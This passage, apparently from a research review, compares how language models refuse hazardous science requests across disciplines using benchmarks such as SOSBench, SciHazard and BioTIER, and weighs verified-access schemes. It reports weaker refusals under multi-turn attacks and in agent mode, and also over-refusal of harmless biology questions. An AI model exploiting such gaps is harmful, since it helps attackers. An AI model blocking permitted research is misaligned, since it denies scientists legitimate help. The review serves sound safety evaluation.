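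Since the unrelated sentence carried over to new harmful requests just as well, the model may not have learned anything about why those requests were dangerous. Training may only have attached a fixed output to a distinction the model could already make. This fits the view in *AlphaAlign* that the ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining. If that view is right, refusal would extend to a science that safety training did not cover only as far as pretraining had taught the model to recognise that science's dangers. However, the new requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so the experiment did not test new subjects.

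Further training on a subject unrelated to safety quickly made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers took one model trained on stock refusals and another trained on natural responses, then trained both on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The model trained on stock refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%. The model trained on natural responses kept more of its refusals but still lost about half, falling from 67.7% to 34.2%.

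The natural responses were also much longer, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of length from that of relevance to the request. With preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, their method reduced harmful answers after further training by only two to four percentage points. All the models were small, and many recent systems already give fuller explanations when they decline.

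By contrast, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a study of how to choose safety examples for use in later training, found refusals particularly effective, perhaps because they give a clear signal. Both findings can be true, since stock refusals may help a model retain safe behaviour while they are included in training, but the effect may fade once they are no longer included. In a small science, a developer who adds safety examples only once may therefore need to test the model again after every later stage of training.

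Another approach is to teach refusal much earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added refusals and explanations of harm to the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, alongside other measures such as filtering. Together these cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers made the added text by rewriting harmful web pages, so a science that rarely appears on such pages would probably also be rare in the added text.

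### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for safe and helpful answers instead of for correctly deciding whether to answer or refuse. That decision often depends on what the request reveals about its purpose. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of relying on apparent purpose with two requests for the same technical information. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutral version in full and declined the one that sounded more suspicious.

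Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. For requests that might assist wrongdoing, the test in OpenAI's policy is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A request with no sign of bad intent can therefore still get a limited answer.

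The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful. GPT-5, which uses safe-completion training, scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts, but the two products differ in many other ways.

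The results for biology were more mixed. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two matched versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. However, GPT-5 was safer than o3 on these prompts, and its failures were milder. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-5 being more capable.

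Safe-completion training probably depends less on topic coverage, because the model does not have to infer a stranger's purpose from a few technical sentences. Dangerous answers in different sciences also share features, such as exact quantities, ordered steps and help with a failed procedure. A model that learns to leave these out in one field might do the same in another. In uncertain cases, it can give a general answer, which is more useful to an honest researcher than a refusal and less useful to an attacker than a full reply.

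The method still requires knowledge of the field. Ordinary science is full of quantities and procedures, and a model that withheld all of them would be useless to scientists. Both the model and the one that scores its answers during training must be able to identify which details would remove a real obstacle to causing harm, and these vary from one technique to another. The method also assigns each safety-related prompt to a category with its own written policy, so somebody must first recognise that the subject needs one.

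Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the method carries over to a science left out of training. To find out, researchers could train two matched models on several sciences, one with refusals and the other with safe completions, and compare them on hazardous and harmless questions from a science that neither model was trained on. Specialists would need to grade the answers, since general reviewers may not notice which detail matters.

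## Do models refuse less in some sciences than in others?

Published tests find large differences between sciences. In SOSBench, a test that scores six sciences separately, nearly every model did worst in pharmacology, and GPT-5 gave harmful answers there almost four times as often as in biology. But pharmacology is a well-studied subject, and the requests differ so much between sciences that it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from safety training.

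### The SOSBench results

Jiang and colleagues built SOSBench from official documents such as drug schedules, fire-safety standards and disease classifications. Experts picked out terms for hazards from these documents, and the researchers added alternative names from scientific databases. They put the terms into templates for harmful requests and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the requests to make them more varied. The final set has 3,000 requests, 500 in each science.

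The researchers put these requests to 26 general-purpose models, mostly from 2025. GPT-5, which agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time in a check, judged whether each answer broke a written usage policy. The policy violation rate of a model $M$ on a set of requests $D$ is

$$\text{PVR}_M(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} I\big(p, M(p)\big)$$

where $M(p)$ is the model's answer to request $p$, and $I$ is 1 if that answer breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. A low rate does not always mean that the model refused, since harmless partial answers and answers from models that knew too little to help also count as 0.

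The table gives the rates for GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with much weaker safeguards. The last column is a simple average over all 26 models. The second column shows how many of the three earlier science safety tests listed by Jiang and colleagues covered each subject.

| Science | Earlier tests | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3 | 0.122 | 0.834 | 0.42 |
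| Physics | 1 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.44 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.108 | 0.814 | 0.46 |
| Psychology | 0 | 0.142 | 0.806 | 0.46 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0.332 | 0.806 | 0.56 |
| Pharmacology | 0 | 0.418 | 0.964 | 0.68 |
| All six | | 0.204 | 0.849 | 0.50 |

GPT-5 broke the policy on 54 of the 500 biology requests and 209 of the 500 pharmacology requests. Its overall rate of 0.204 is the average of the rates for the six sciences, since each has the same number of requests, but it is not close to the rate for any of them. Four sciences have rates between 0.10 and 0.14, while the rates for medicine and pharmacology are much higher. With 500 requests per science, chance could easily produce the small difference between biology and chemistry, but not the difference between biology and pharmacology.

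DeepSeek-R1 gave violating answers to at least 80% of the requests in every science, so its rates could differ by at most 20 percentage points between sciences. Its rate was still highest in pharmacology, as it was for 24 of the 26 models. The exceptions were o4-mini, whose rate was highest in medicine, and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, whose rate was highest in chemistry.

### Why pharmacology?

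Jiang and colleagues suggest that models are less safe in subjects that earlier safety tests covered less. This explanation does not involve how much pretraining text a science has. Tests could affect safety training if developers write more safety examples for subjects they know outsiders will test.

Thin coverage in earlier tests doesn't explain the results very well. All three tests covered biology and none covered psychology, yet the two sciences have the same average violation rate. Only one test covered physics, the science in which GPT-5 did best. Thin coverage may have contributed to the pharmacology result, but something else must explain why pharmacology differs from psychology.

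A shortage of pretraining text is an even less likely cause. SOSBench takes its pharmacology terms from public lists of abused and controlled drugs, which people write about constantly in news reports, health advice and web forums. Weak refusals in pharmacology are therefore evidence against the idea that models refuse least in the subjects with the least pretraining text. But nobody has counted the relevant documents, so this relies on a judgement about how much text exists.

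Differences between models are also larger than differences between sciences. On the same 500 biology requests, the violation rate ranged from 0.056 for Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning to 0.894 for xAI's Grok-3. The widest gap between two sciences for any one model was 0.54, for GPT-4.1. Kandpal and colleagues found that large web collections cover much the same facts, so these models were probably trained on similar amounts of text about each science. The differences between models more likely come from their developers' choices in post-training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusal and over-refusal, reaches a similar conclusion, based on its finding that behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family across sizes and generations.

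Reasoning before answering also made a large difference. When the researchers switched it on, the violation rate in pharmacology fell from 0.784 to 0.374 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.356 to 0.112 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model had the same training in both modes, so it must have learned enough to avoid many of the violations it committed without reasoning. Scarce safety examples could still explain why it needed reasoning to avoid them.

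More reasoning did not always make models safer. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), its overall rate of harmful answers rose from 0.125 to 0.167. They counted the visible reasoning as part of the answer, and a model can write something harmful there even if its final answer is safe.

The differences between sciences nearly disappeared when the researchers attacked the models. On a 300-request version of the test, GPT-4.1's rates ranged from 0.14 in chemistry to 0.80 in pharmacology without an attack, and from 0.86 to 0.98 under an automated attack spread over several messages. The results without an attack therefore show how readily a model helps someone who simply asks, and a low rate in one science may mean little extra protection against a determined attacker.

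### The requests are not equally serious

SOSBench does not match its requests for severity across sciences. It takes the hazards for each science from a different set of rules, which Jiang and colleagues list on the test's website. The physics requests draw on international rules for transporting radioactive material and on technologies linked to weapons of mass destruction. The pharmacology requests draw partly on Schedule III, the middle of the five US tiers of controlled drugs. The medicine requests include unsafe clinical advice, and the psychology requests include ways to manipulate people.

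Developers may sensibly be stricter about radioactive material than about Schedule III drugs, because a bad answer about radioactive material could endanger many people, while one about a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it. They may also allow some information about illegal drugs because it helps users avoid an overdose. The violation rate is not adjusted for severity, and Jiang and colleagues name a score that is as a future improvement.

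Most of the requests in SOSBench also have little to do with the catastrophic risks that dominate discussion of dual-use science. Automated sorting put 41% of them under illicit behaviour, 26% under unlicensed advice and risky decisions, 15% under misinformation, 12% under self-harm and only 4% under violence and terrorism. More of the requests are for harmful written material (37%) than for instructions (24%). A model could therefore do badly on SOSBench because it writes misleading health articles, even if it is careful about pathogens.

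The researchers tested candidate requests on three small models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, and dropped all the requests about a term if none of the models gave a harmful answer to any version. The rates therefore overstate how often models would fail on a random sample of harmful requests. The size of this overstatement may also differ between sciences. If the small models refused almost everything in one science, only unusual requests would remain there, while typical requests would remain in a science where the models refused little.

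The selection may have removed the most relevant cases for data-sparse fields. Small models store far fewer rare facts than large ones, so a small model may give no harmful answer about an obscure hazard because it has never learned about it. The researchers recognise this possibility and deliberately drop such requests. Some obscure terms may have survived anyway, since a small model can invent an answer that sounds harmful, and the automated grader at that stage might not have noticed that it was invented.

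SOSBench contains few obscure requests. In an automated rating, only 9.8% of them needed professional or highly specialised knowledge to understand. The test is therefore a better guide to how models handle the technical vocabulary of large sciences than to how they handle small sciences.

### Few safe answers seem to come from ignorance

Jiang and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out how often models gave safe answers only because they lacked the knowledge to give dangerous ones. They asked five models to answer yes or no to whether their knowledge was sufficient to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in the harmful requests. If a model had given a safe answer to a harmful request but answered no to this question, the researchers attributed that safe answer to ignorance.

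Safe answers that came from ignorance ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 9.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. These are presumably shares of all answers, because the chart of the results also includes harmful ones. If so, ignorance accounts for a larger share of the safe answers alone. Grok-3's figure is 2.6%, but it gave safe answers to only 16% of the requests, so about one in six of its safe answers came from ignorance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the proportion is about one in 23.

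The pilot is good evidence that ignorance is not the main source of safe answers on this test, though it probably understates how many come from ignorance. Models often overrate what they know, and a model that recognises a substance's name may still be unable to answer competently about it. The selection had also removed many requests that small models knew nothing about. Ignorance could explain many more of the safe answers in a test of obscure subfields.

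### Specialised science models are no safer

Jiang and colleagues tested six specialised models and found none safer than the better general models, although extra training in a science might be expected to help a model recognise that science's dangers. The specialised models' overall violation rates ranged from 0.593 for ChemDFM, a chemistry model, to 0.915 for BioMistral, a biomedical model. BioMistral did worse than all 26 general models in the main comparison.

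The researchers suggest two causes. Further training on scientific text can weaken a model's existing safety training, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that formulaic refusals are easy to overwrite. Other specialised models start from a base model with no safety training, and their developers then add too little.

Specialist models do not seem to lose safety mainly in their own subject. ChemDFM did better in chemistry than in any other science, and BioMistral's rate in biology was slightly below its overall rate. All six specialist models did worst in pharmacology, as did most general models. If the first cause is right, extra scientific training seems to weaken refusals in general.

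The comparison mixes the effects of specialisation and model size, because four of the six specialised models have only seven or eight billion parameters and the researchers compared them with much larger commercial products. To measure the effect of specialisation alone, they would need to compare each specialised model with the model it was trained from.

*SciHazard*, a July 2026 test with questions from 12 disciplines, also includes three specialised science systems, whose refusal rates varied widely. Intern-S1-Pro refused 68.0% of the harmful questions, more than most general models did, while S1-VL-32B refused 44.6%. InternAgent, which carries out research tasks, refused only 8.3%. A specialised model can therefore refuse often if its developers train it to, but when these three did answer, their answers were no less harmful than those of general models.

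These results suggest that teaching a model more science does not by itself make it more careful. A developer who makes up for the shortage of text in a small field by building a model for it would still need to supply safety examples and test the result.

### Plain questions against specialised requests

GPT-4.1 broke the policy on half of the SOSBench requests, although Jiang and colleagues note that models like it can score zero for harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of general harmful requests. This suggests that technical content weakens refusals. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it tests both plain and specialised questions in the same science.

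The lab tested 18 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations. It used a biology set and a chemistry set of plainly worded harmful questions from a collection called SciKnowEval. It also used an earlier version of the SOSBench requests in both subjects. The table shows the refusal rates averaged over the 21 configurations.

| | Plain harmful questions | SOSBench requests |
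|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73% | 45% |
| Chemistry | 19% | 61% |

In biology, 19 of the 21 configurations refused the specialised requests less often than the plain questions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, refused 54.9% of the plain questions and 12.8% of the specialised requests. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. On their own, the biology results seem to be strong evidence that safety training works for obvious dangers but not for technical ones.

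In chemistry, by contrast, 20 of the 21 configurations refused the specialised requests more often than the plain ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% of the plain chemistry questions and 53.8% of the specialised ones. The results probably differ between the two sciences because the plain biology and chemistry questions differ in how dangerous they are, or in how dangerous they look. Technical language is unlikely to make models less careful in biology but more careful in chemistry.

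Whether chemistry or biology appears less protected depends on the questions used. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that safeguards are weaker in chemistry, and the results on the plain questions support that. On the SOSBench requests, however, the models refused more often in chemistry than in biology.

The lab also tested each model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 71.6%, yet it refused every plain biology question and 74% of the specialised requests. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% but refused only 63% of the plain questions and 39% of the specialised requests. Less knowledge of a subject evidently does not always mean fewer refusals. But this compares different models, and a single model could still refuse less in the subjects where its knowledge is weakest.

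Newer models showed the same pattern in biology later in 2025. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reports in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful SciKnowEval questions, but only 15% refused that share of the SOSBench biology requests and 30% refused that share of the SOSBench chemistry requests. Shanghai AI Lab's 2026 edition of its report covers five other kinds of risk and does not update the results for biology or chemistry.

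### SciHazard and research agents

*SciHazard* tries to fix some of these problems. Its 2,400 harmful questions cover seven sciences that deal with physical hazards, from chemistry to agriculture, and five other disciplines, including law and economics. Each has a severity level from one to five. Another 600 questions are harmless. They reuse alarming terms from the harmful ones but are about defence, detection or emergency care.

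The researchers tested 31 systems. The 19 standard models refused about 52% of the harmful questions on average, and individual models ranged from 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout to 82.2% for OpenAI's o3. These rates combine all 12 disciplines, so they cannot show whether models refuse less in one science than in another.

A refusal rate can be misleading. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the harmful questions, yet its answers were the least harmful of any standard model's. They scored 1.78 on the paper's harm scale, which runs up to 5, compared with 3.37 for o3's answers. A reply counts as a refusal only if it contains a typical refusal phrase and nothing of substance, so a cautious general answer, of the kind that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, counts as an answer. A science could therefore have a low refusal rate because the model answers harmful questions about it cautiously.

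A high refusal rate on harmful questions can also mislead, because the model may refuse harmless ones at least as often. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of the harmful questions and 54.7% of the harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 54.5% and 74.8%, respectively. A comparison between sciences would therefore need both rates for each science.

Refusal rates changed most when models worked as research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report. The table shows how often the same or closely related models refused harmful questions in each role. DeerFlow and WebThinker are open-source programs that run a model as a research agent.

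| Model | Refusals on its own | Refusals as a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 45.0% (o3 Deep Research) |
| o3-mini | 73.2% | 34.2% (DeerFlow), 41.7% (WebThinker) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 25.8% (DeerFlow), 12.1% (WebThinker) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | 52.5% (DeerFlow), 59.2% (WebThinker) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 63.1% (Gemini Deep Research) |

The rows for DeerFlow and WebThinker are the most informative because the underlying model stays the same, whereas a commercial product such as o3 Deep Research may differ from o3 in its training as well as its tools. The agents based on o3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also refused none of the harmless questions, while the same models on their own refused between 17% and 55% of them. Working as an agent seems to have made these models more compliant in general, and not especially so on dangerous science.

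Gemini is the exception, since its agent refused slightly more often. But the answers the agent did give scored 29% higher for harm than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suggest that the agent's searches supplied hazardous knowledge that the model lacked.

In a small science, working as a research agent could therefore weaken two protections, the model's lack of knowledge and its refusals. Testing agents on *SciHazard*'s questions and reporting the results by discipline could show whether they lose more of their caution in obscure fields.

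### Nobody has compared refusals with text frequency

No published study appears to have measured both how much text there is about a science and how often models refuse harmful questions about it. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents but tested knowledge rather than refusal, and the studies that compare refusal across sciences did not count documents. In a different setting, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* suggests that gaps in training data explain why models protect some demographic groups less than others, but notes that a model's behaviour alone cannot confirm this.

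The closest evidence is that models tend to decline obscure but harmless questions. Badhe and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty for wrong answers in post-training. Researchers who simply counted refusals would mistake this caution about being wrong for caution about causing harm.

Researchers could build a better study largely from existing material. Every SOSBench request contains a term from an official document or an alternative name for that term, so they could count how often each hazard appears in a public pretraining collection and check whether models violate policy more often for rare hazards than for common ones in the same science. They would need to put back the requests that the small models failed to answer, since these probably include many of the rarest hazards.

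Researchers could better compare sciences by using questions at the same *SciHazard* severity level. The levels reflect both how strictly regulators control a hazard and how openly harmful the request is. The match would still be imperfect, because each discipline has its own scale of regulation and a level-four question in economics may involve less harm than one in biology.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) matches requests more closely, but only within biology. It has 47 sets of three prompts that keep the task the same and change only the level of biological risk. Researchers could write similar sets for well-documented and little-documented fields to measure how sharply a model's refusals increase with risk in each.

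## Are refusals even across biology?

Refusals are uneven within biology as well as between sciences. The clearest evidence comes from BioTIER, a test that SecureBio published in July 2026. The four models that refused dangerous questions most often still answered up to 83% of those on one theme, and most of the 52 models tested answered all of them. Nobody has shown that the models' training data contains little about this theme, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

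### How BioTIER sorts biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, start from the view that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could help someone cause a catastrophe. They want models to withhold that fraction from almost everyone, reserve a middle group of topics for scientists with verified credentials, and answer everything else. Fifteen PhD specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand, and expert reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds.

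| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the highest risk | No general users; only specially vetted researchers who test what a model still knows |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about risky topics | Everyone |

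The top and middle tiers contain the 398 prompts that a model should refuse when an unverified user asks. The main score is the percentage of these prompts that the model refuses. A model that refused the whole top tier and answered the whole middle tier would score 63%, so a middling score doesn't show whether a model withholds the most dangerous material.

The researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message and without tools. A block by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models voted on whether the answer provided the content the user had asked for. A vague general answer counted as a refusal, while a partial answer with warnings did not.

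Scoring rules like these make a large difference. GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts but only 18.8% of the harmful questions in *SciHazard*, which counts cautious general answers as answers rather than refusals. The questions also differ, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. BioTIER measures refusal better than danger because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. A confidently invented answer counts against a model as much as a correct one.

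### Large differences between models

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Weidener and colleagues found a similar spread in RefusalBench, where 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same research prompts.

Every open-weight model fell in the lower half of BioTIER's range. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, compared with 73.4% for the same company's GPT-5. Filters probably account for part of the gap, since a developer can put a classifier in front of a model it hosts but can't force one on people who download the weights. But keeping the weights private doesn't by itself ensure a high refusal rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11–26%. Google's next generation refused about 45–54%, and OpenAI's about 47–73%.

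Anthropic's models differ from one another just as much. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps to the stricter protections that Anthropic gives its most capable models. As on SOSBench, the developer's choices explain such differences better than a shortage of training data does.

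Sonnet 4 also shows how much results depend on which areas of biology a test covers and what it counts as a violation. With reasoning switched on, it had the lowest biology violation rate of any model on SOSBench, 5.6%. Yet it answered about 72% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. SOSBench's grader might have passed some of those answers, particularly in the middle tier. But even if Sonnet 4 answered every middle-tier prompt, it must have answered at least 55% of the top tier to reach that total. Its good results on SOSBench's biology questions evidently did not extend to the prompts that SecureBio's experts consider most dangerous.

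Over-refusal was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the strictest Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Opus 4.7 (78.7%). They mostly refused questions close to dangerous topics, not ordinary biology. Claude models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

The near-perfect scores of other models may slightly overstate how well they tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, so a model could partly separate the two groups by style. RefusalBench avoids this problem by using matched prompts.

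### The theme that most models answered

BioTIER also groups its prompts by theme. The four strictest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, each refused 94–96% of the dangerous prompts, but a single theme accounted for 42–45% of those they wrongly answered. The overall refusal rates alone would make their safeguards look nearly complete. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety.

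Most models from all ten developers answered every prompt on the theme, so the weakness is not unique to Anthropic. More generally, cautious models tended to refuse nearly everything that less cautious models refused, and more besides, though two of xAI's Grok models were exceptions. What makes a dangerous request easy or hard to catch seems to be largely the same across developers.

Scarce pretraining text could be the common factor. Large text collections cover much the same material, so if little text discusses the dangers of a subject, every developer's models might fail to recognise a hazardous request about it. But several other causes would produce the same result. Developers may all have left the subject out of their safety policies, perhaps because they worked from similar lists of threats. Or they may have considered it and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts did.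 The requests might also resemble routine science so closely that even a model with good knowledge of the subject fails to recognise the hazard.

The paper's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because Marshall and colleagues did not measure how much text exists about each theme and did not know how many safety examples developers had written for it.

The accuracy of the model's answers would help explain a gap in refusals. Accurate answers would make the gap more dangerous, but they would also make a general shortage of training text a less likely cause. Text about the subject's dangers could still be scarce.

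Researchers with access to the prompts could test these explanations without publishing the theme. Specialists could grade the answers, and the researchers could ask each model separately whether the requests are hazardous. A developer could then add safety examples on the theme and run the test again. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says developers and verified biosecurity researchers can apply for access, and SecureBio plans more detailed tests of the gaps it has found.

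### Refusals can change within weeks

SecureBio repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the four had changed a great deal only weeks after the first runs.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
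| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The rise in Gemini's refusals seems to come from a new filter. None of its refusals in May were blocks at the API, the channel through which other software reaches the model, but nearly all of them were in July. Google could therefore raise refusals across much of hazardous biology without changing the model's training data. The July score is also a poor measure of Gemini's safety training.

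The four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini's result as evidence that greater safety need not make a model less useful. That holds for the harmless prompts, but 149 of the 398 prompts in the refusal score come from the middle tier, which they want verified scientists to be able to use. BioTIER counts refusing those prompts as correct, so the score doesn't measure how much such refusals hinder a working virologist.

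Changes this large also make any ranking less reliable, since the first runs took place on different days. The published results cover April to July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since then. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker and says it will update it regularly as new models come out. The paper's tests used single messages in English and no deliberate attacks, so even a current high score would not show how well a model resists a persistent user.

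### The case for verified access

BioTIER's middle tier is only useful if a developer can tell which users are scientists. Wybitul proposes that developers refuse dual-use requests by default and let users unlock particular categories by proving who they are. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per person, might be enough for moderately risky topics. The riskiest might require a certificate showing that the user can handle dangerous pathogens responsibly.

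The argument is strongest where models already refuse. If a developer asks for proof only in those cases, honest users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal as they do now or verify themselves and get an answer. Safety doesn't have to suffer either, as long as the checks deter nearly all attackers.

Asking users to verify themselves is harder to justify where models now answer freely, because it inconveniences honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most of the burden would fall on people who study or treat infections, although many of them would only have to verify themselves once.

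Working biologists have reason to want such a scheme. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a bioengineer who described using leading models in May 2026 as a daily frustration. In one SecureBio assessment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two expert tests, on human pathology and molecular biology. OpenAI also concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

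OpenAI has two schemes for vetted organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one that lets them use the company's main models for approved biological work. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. The institution must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report any misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

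The other covers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), access began with qualified business customers in the United States in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

Anthropic took longer to offer biologists its strongest models. In August 2026, it narrowed the classifier on Fable 5, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The classifier still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

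Later that month, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but kept biologists and chemists on its less capable Opus models, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. The company was then enrolling the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for wider use of its most capable models through a Life Sciences Verification Program, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains.

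### Objections to verified access

Verifying who someone is may not show what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which working scientists, some with institutional or state backing, used Claude for research that Anthropic thought could support biological weapons. These scientists might have passed a check of scientific credentials alone.

Outside experts could not tell from the requests whether the work had a sinister purpose. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that he would also need to look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. Even a military affiliation doesn't prove a sinister purpose, since armed forces also pay for research that protects their troops from disease. A developer that approves thousands of applicants is unlikely to investigate each one that thoroughly.

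Marshall and colleagues also worry about shared or faked credentials and about institutions that supervise their staff badly. OpenAI's conditions address some of this by making the institution responsible for its users, whom it should know better than an AI company does. This safeguard still depends on how well the institution supervises them.

Exemptions can also grow beyond what anyone monitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover the contractors' chats over 11 months. The contractors were not part of a scheme for verified scientists, but the case shows how much traffic such a gap can let through. A developer that relaxes its filters for one group needs another way to monitor it.

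Strict requirements may exclude legitimate scientists. Wybitul points out that some countries don't offer the relevant certificates, and suggests that developers review applicants from those countries by hand. A university or drug company can also appoint someone to oversee insider threats far more easily than a small laboratory can. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends matching restrictions to the risk of each tool and keeping access equitable. Verification also reduces privacy, because it links a named person to everything they ask.

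Checks by one company also do little if another company's model answers freely. In one of the five cases, the researchers took their request to a model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Verification would still restrict access to help that only the newest closed models can give, but they may not keep that lead for long on any particular task.

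Verified access cannot help when the safeguards don't detect that a request is hazardous. Most models answered questions on BioTIER's anonymised theme for anyone who asked, so users would never have had to verify themselves. In a small field, developers would first have to learn which questions are dangerous, and researchers might have no recognised certificate to show.

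## Do models recognise a hazard, or only the words that go with it?

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model recognised a hazard. A model can understand that a request is dangerous and help anyway, and a filter can block a harmless question because it contains the name of a virus. Hazard recognition therefore has to be tested separately. Such tests suggest that large general-purpose models recognise most hazards when asked about them directly. In biology, though, refusals often depend more on a request's wording than on its danger, largely because many of them come from filters.

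### Laboratory accidents

Questions about how to avoid accidents are a convenient test of whether a model recognises hazards, because it has little reason to refuse them. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on hazards in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026. Testing whether models recognise these hazards is somewhat urgent, since more than 10% of the graduate researchers they surveyed at the University of Notre Dame regularly used language models to help design experiments.

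The test has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of which include an image. It also has 3,128 open questions about 404 written laboratory scenes. In about half of the open questions, the model must list the hazards in a scene, and in the rest it must predict what an unsafe action would cause. GPT-4o drafted much of the material, and human experts checked it.

GPT-4o got 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-R1 did best at predicting consequences, with 85.9%. Listing hazards was harder, with a top score of 67.9% from the small GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

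The scores for listing hazards partly reflect answer length, because a longer list has more chances to match the expected answers. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards per answer, GPT-4o overtook GPT-4o-mini. The models' omissions are more informative. On average, models covered 70% of the most common hazards in a scene but only 53% of the problems caused by improper operation. In one scene with heated solvents, GPT-4o focused on the risk of fire and omitted burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Models usually identified that there was danger but misjudged which dangers mattered, which was also their most frequent error on the multiple-choice questions.

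A shortage of text doesn't obviously explain the models' weak areas. On multiple-choice questions, even the best models did worse on radiation, physical hazards, equipment use and electrical safety. In the written scenes, models struggled most with chemistry, cryogenic liquids (extremely cold liquefied gases) and general laboratory safety. Nobody has counted the documents on these subjects, but electrical safety and general laboratory safety are common topics.

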